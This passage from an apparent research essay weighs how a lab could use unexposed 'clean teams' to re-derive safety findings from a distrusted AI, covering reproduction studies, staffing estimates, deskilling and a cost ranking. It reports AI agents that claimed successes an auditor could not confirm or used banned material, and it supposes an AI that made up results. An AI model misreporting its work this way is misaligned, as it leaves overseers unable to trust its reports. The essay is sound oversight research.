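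The two teams should also stay apart until the judges have finished. Gao and Xiao found that written reviews from other AIs hardly reduced the spread of the agents' answers. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, but largely because the agents copied them. People might copy less, but if the clean team changes its definition of deception after meeting the exposed researchers, nobody will be able to tell whether it was persuaded or gave in.

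Comparing the two results can't reveal a mistake that both sides made, such as overlooking evasions. The judges could check for such mistakes by asking people who have seen neither definition to read a random sample of the conversations that both tests scored as honest and judge whether the user was misled.

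## How much work it takes, and who is left to do it

The clean team in the worked example might need five people for three months. Meanwhile, the laboratory has lost the use of its AI and may have to decide within weeks whether to keep using its current model. Someone who thinks an AI's influence lasts and that a separate team would make different mistakes could still decide the result isn't worth the wait.

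Nobody has measured how much work re-derivation takes or how often it succeeds. The nearest evidence comes from people who rebuilt machine-learning methods from published papers without using the original code. Their job was easier in one respect, because they knew what they were supposed to build.

### Rebuilding a method from its description

Raff reproduced 162 of the 255 papers he tried, or 63.5%. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and the year of publication made no difference to whether he succeeded. One took him four and a half years of on-and-off work.

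Readability was the best predictor of whether Raff could reproduce a paper. He measured it by how many times he had to read the paper before he thought he had implemented the whole method. He reproduced every paper he needed to read only once. The papers that took six or more readings were about three to six pages shorter than the others, and he suspects that page limits led to the omission of details he needed. He also did better with papers that listed their training settings and worse with papers that had many equations per page.

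Raff did not record why each attempt failed. Looking back, he blamed ambiguous notation, missing steps, and settings that seemed minor but changed the results. He rarely suspected that a result was false. So if a clean team can't rebuild method M from the distrusted AI's description, that is only weak evidence that the AI made up its results. The evidence would be stronger if someone had already checked the description for missing details, as a monitor did in Anthropic's August study.

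Two of Raff's results would worry a safety laboratory. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one, and much of the research on large models needs clusters. He also failed to reproduce every paper he tried on fairness or Bayesian methods. Raff says he isn't an expert in all the topics he covered and warns against reading much into the differences between them. But a clean team recruited from a neighboring field would be in a similar position. Raff also made all the attempts himself, so someone else might have had quite different results.

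### The best helpers are exposed

Raff emailed questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and only one of the 24 whose authors did not.

The gap between 85% and 4% probably exaggerates how much the replies helped. Raff often wrote to authors because a paper lacked some detail, so many of the 24 were probably difficult to reproduce anyway. By comparison, he reproduced about 68% of the 205 papers whose authors he did not contact. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that getting a reply may have motivated him to keep trying. Still, the answers themselves very likely made a considerable difference.

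A clean team can't rely on M's author for help, because that author is the distrusted AI and its answers deserve no more trust than its report. The next best source is the researchers who spent months working with the AI. They know which settings make training fail and which tools have bugs, but they might pass on the AI's ideas along with the practical advice.

Written questions through the gatekeeper are a reasonable compromise. Suppose the team reports that training collapses after 300 steps and asks whether anyone has seen this before. The gatekeeper could pass on the answer "use a lower learning rate with the largest model" (the learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model). She should hold back "that stops if you train on short examples of admitted mistakes", because that fix reveals M.

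This works best when the team is rebuilding M from the full description. The team already has the AI's account, so an answer that fills in a missing setting gives away little more. Raff's figures describe this kind of work and apply much less to the earlier stage, when the team has only the question and no description to clarify. At that stage, the team's questions should mostly be about the models and equipment, and the gatekeeper should refuse to say whether a plan looks promising or what counts as deception.

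Written answers are slower than a conversation, though, and the people answering can't point out a problem the team hasn't noticed. Raff thinks part of the benefit of corresponding with authors may have come from open-ended discussion, much of which the gatekeeper would have to prevent.

### How much skilled people get done in 48 hours

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of how well AI agents replicate research, gave each participant a recent machine-learning paper and a list of clarifications from its authors, but banned the use of the authors' code. Each paper's authors also helped write a detailed marking scheme, with points for writing the right code, getting it to run and matching the published results.

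For comparison with the agents, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning. Three people tried each paper, and the organizers assigned each person to the papers that person felt most confident about. After a week, only the best of the three continued. On the three papers with a full 48 hours of work, the best attempts earned an average of 41.4% of the available points.

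These people were well suited to the work, could use AI assistants, and had the authors' clarifications from the start, yet they completed less than half of it. But they had only 48 hours, including time when experiments ran unattended. A clean team with three months should get much further with M's description. In the question-only stage, though, the team would also have to invent a method and a test, which PaperBench did not require.

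Checking is far quicker with the original code. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, describe seven events in 2024 at which 288 researchers worked in 103 small teams. Each team had seven hours with a social science paper, its data and its code, and 94% of the teams working without AI reproduced the chosen results. Reproducing a study costs about $365 on average at ten leading economics journals, and the American Economic Association spends about $750 per article on data checks.

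Re-running M's code might take a day, while rebuilding M from a description could take weeks. A laboratory would be foolish to convene a clean team before re-running the code.

### Could other AI systems do the work?

A laboratory short of people might turn to an AI it still trusts. Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned their teams to work without AI, to use ChatGPT as an assistant, or to let ChatGPT lead. Members of the AI-led teams were not supposed to read the paper, data or code themselves. Teams also looked for coding errors, which counted as major if they could affect the paper's claims:

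| Type of team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as the human-only teams, but found fewer than half as many major errors. That is a large drawback for a clean team, whose main purpose is to find serious mistakes. However, the AI-assisted teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far weaker than current models, and the human-only teams may have tried harder because they felt more responsible for the outcome. A sensible precaution would be for the clean team to look for faults in its own test before asking an AI to look for them.

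Newer agents still have much more trouble when the code is missing. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had the paper and whatever its authors had released:

| What the authors had released | Papers the best agent reproduced |
|---|---|
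| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The three rows cover different papers, so some of the decline may come from harder papers rather than missing code. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the strongest current agents would probably do better than the ones they tested. They also had no people attempt the same papers, so we can't tell how many failures came from problems in the papers.

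In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents that successfully rebuilt a method usually did this check before running expensive experiments. A clean team that has only the question can't do it, because the gatekeeper withholds the AI's numbers. The team needs other ways to catch its bugs, such as running its scoring program on conversations that people have already marked by hand.

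The agents cost about $12 per run and $66 per confirmed success. At that price, a laboratory could have a trusted agent try to rebuild every finding on its list from the written descriptions, then give its people the ones the agent fails to rebuild. It should check the agents' results, because they reported success in 128 runs and a separate auditing model confirmed only 73.

The laboratory would also need to watch what the agents read. In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 agent runs for using banned material, such as the original authors' code. They found these runs by searching the logs for banned web addresses, but this search would not catch an agent that remembered the code from its training.

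### How many unexposed researchers are there?

Surveys show that most researchers now use some kind of AI, but that doesn't mean they have been exposed to the distrusted one. Counting every AI user as exposed would greatly understate the number of unexposed people.

Knowledgespeak's *AI adoption among researchers has reached 84% as expectations undergo major adjustment* (2025) reports a survey by the publisher Wiley of more than 2,400 researchers. The share using AI tools rose from 57% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, and the share using them for research and publication rose from 45% to 62%. *How AI is transforming researchers daily work* describes a 2025 survey by another publisher, Elsevier, in which only 58% had used AI for work. The difference shows how much these numbers depend on the question and on who answers it.

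In a March 2026 Springer Nature survey with 10,480 responses, nearly half of the respondents said they often used AI to gather information and edit papers (*Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows*, 2026). The figure was about 48% for people with less than three years' experience and 34% for those with 20 years or more. A laboratory might therefore find suitable people more easily among senior researchers, who are also more likely to have settled views from before the AI began its work.

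None of these published results shows how many people used a particular model or what they asked it. A large share of outside researchers may have used the distrusted AI if it is a popular product, but nobody outside the laboratory will have used an unreleased one.

If recruits have used the same AI as the laboratory's staff, it matters what they used it for. Someone who asked it to correct their grammar is unlikely to have learned its definition of deception, but someone who asked it how to measure deception may have received much the same answer as the staff did. The laboratory should therefore ask recruits whether they ever discussed the subject with that AI, and check their saved conversations where it can.

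A rough calculation shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose 1,000 specialists outside the laboratory could do the work, which is probably generous. Take Wiley's 84% as the share who use any AI, and suppose half of those have used the distrusted one. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that only 13% of specialists have read nothing built on its deception research. If one specialist in ten could leave other work for three months, the numbers are:

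| Who may join | People who qualify | People available |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who has never used any AI | 160 | 16 |
| Anyone who has never used the distrusted AI | 580 | 58 |
| Anyone who has read nothing built on its deception research | 134 | 13 |
| Anyone who has neither used it nor read such work | 78 | 8 |
| Anyone who has never used any AI and has read no such work | 21 | 2 |

Eight people are enough for one team of five, but not for a second team, a reviewer and judges as well. If the laboratory never published the AI's findings, it could choose from 58 people. Excluding everyone who has ever used any AI would leave two people and do little to keep out the distrusted AI's ideas. These figures are probably somewhat low because they were calculated as if using the AI and reading about its work were unrelated, when the same people probably do both.

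The laboratory would also have to rely partly on what recruits say about their past use of AI. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that Peking University researchers examined more than 75,000 papers and found only 76 that disclosed using AI writing tools, about one in 40 of those they suspected of using them. A recruit has less reason than an author to feel embarrassed, but someone who wants the job has a reason not to mention an old conversation with a chatbot.

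Even people who qualify may not want to work without AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encountered this reluctance when it repeated an experiment on how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. Participants chose tasks from their own projects, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

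METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. It thinks the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks. A laboratory could pay more and let the team use an approved AI, as the sample brief does. Because an approved AI is an option, METR's experience is mainly an argument against banning AI altogether. But some good candidates may still decline if the only safe assistant is an outdated model.

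### Two ways to lose expertise

Excluding researchers who saw the AI's work means losing their practical knowledge. They may know, for example, that models often answer differently when a conversation looks like a test, or that a popular scoring program mishandles long replies. A newcomer could spend weeks discovering this, or might never discover it. The team is allowed to read papers that predate the AI, which contain some of this knowledge, but a lot of it is never published.

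The exposed researchers may also have become worse at designing tests and finding bugs if they let the AI do both for a year. Their greater experience would then be a weaker reason to prefer them.

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill this way comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centers. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced such a system. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

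The doctors may have come to depend on the AI, but the patients could also have differed between the two periods. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of cases.

A larger Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of procedures before that period and 30.0% after it.

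The trial doesn't settle the matter either, because it wasn't randomized and the AI had not measurably helped the six experienced doctors even while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it. Their detection rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results are consistent with a small loss of skill, but a loss as large as the Polish study suggested looks unlikely, at least in these clinics.

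There is better evidence that AI can stop people from learning something new. In the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems. Some could use GPT-5 for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. They solved fewer of those three than people who had worked alone, and gave up sooner. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that across all the trials in this research, which had 1,222 participants, the harm was greatest among people who had asked the AI for solutions instead of hints.

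The same review describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin that is closer to a laboratory's situation. Professional software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who learned without it, and they were not significantly faster. Engineers who used the AI to understand the code seemed to learn more than those who had it do the work, though the engineers chose for themselves how to use it.

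These experiments measure what people learned over a short period, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results alone do not show a lasting loss of skill. The results are most worrying for junior researchers who joined the laboratory after the AI had taken over the work. A senior researcher who had already spent years designing deception tests is more like the Norwegian doctors.

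Skill loss from using AI gives a laboratory little reason to prefer people who never saw the AI's work, because most of them use some AI too. It would do better to measure the skill directly. Starace and colleagues screened their PhDs with a technical test, and a laboratory could give both groups of candidates the same short task to do without AI, such as finding faults planted in a test for another kind of bad behavior.

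### When a clean team is worth the price

The evidence on cost favors limited use. Clean teams are slow and hard to staff, so a laboratory should save them for conclusions that matter a great deal and that it can't check well in cheaper ways. One way to rank the candidates is

priority = D × U / C

where D is the damage if the conclusion is wrong, on a scale from 0 to 100. U is the chance that it has a serious fault that cheaper checks would miss and a clean team would catch. C is the cost of redoing it in person-weeks.

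The easier checks come first because they can change U a great deal with little effort. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, propose that reviewers recompute a paper's scores from the authors' saved outputs. Five experienced reviewers needed about five minutes for a short scoring script and 45 minutes to an hour for a long one. Recomputing the scores can't show whether the authors forged the outputs, but it will catch many scoring mistakes.

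Suppose that the laboratory has finished such checks on M and on two other claims by the AI. One is that a script removes 99% of the test questions that have leaked into training data. The other is that models become less sycophantic as they get larger. With invented numbers, the ranking might look like this:

| Claim | D | U | C | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M cuts deceptive answers from 20% to 4% | 100 | 15% | 60 | 0.25 |
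| The script removes 99% of leaked test questions | 30 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.03 |
| Larger models are less sycophantic | 2 | 30% | 200 | 0.003 |

M comes first because the safety argument for a model already in use depends on it. The 60 person-weeks come from five people working for 12 weeks.

The script matters too, because leaked questions would inflate the scores of several projects. But anyone can test it, even someone who has seen the AI's work, by planting 1,000 known questions in a sample of the data, running the script, and counting how many are left.

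The sycophancy claim is the hardest to check, because checking it would mean training several models from scratch. But nobody has based a decision on it, so the laboratory can mark it as unverified and put off checking it until somebody needs it.

The laboratory has the same option for M. It could remove M from its safety argument and test the current model directly, or go back to an earlier model trained without M. If either is practical, D falls and the clean team may be unnecessary.

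Before hiring five people, the laboratory should also ask which part of M it doubts. In the worked example, the fault was in the AI's test, which ignored evasive answers. Suppose the test accounts for 12 of the 15 percentage points in U, and three unexposed people could write a new one in two weeks for exposed researchers to run. Redoing only the test then has a priority of 100 × 0.12 / 6, or 2.0, which is eight times the priority of redoing everything. The full clean team would then address only the remaining three points, so its priority would drop to 100 × 0.03 / 60, or 0.05.

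Three people for two weeks are also much easier to find than five for three months. Since the laboratory used the AI's test to judge two other methods, a new test would help it check those as well. The laboratory might still want the full team if M fails the new test and it needs a replacement developed without the AI's work.

A supporter of the strict rule could fairly object that exposed researchers would probably estimate U, and that they would give a low figure to any fault they had learned to overlook. This objection applies most to judgments about what to measure. The laboratory could let exposed researchers estimate D, because they know which projects used which findings, and ask outsiders to estimate U. But the outsiders would have to read about M to do so, which would rule them out of the clean team and further reduce the small supply of eligible people.

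Rough estimates are enough for the ranking. U for M would have to be below 2%, instead of 15%, for redoing M to rank below redoing the script. Deciding where in the ranking to stop is harder, and depends on how many unexposed people the laboratory has found.
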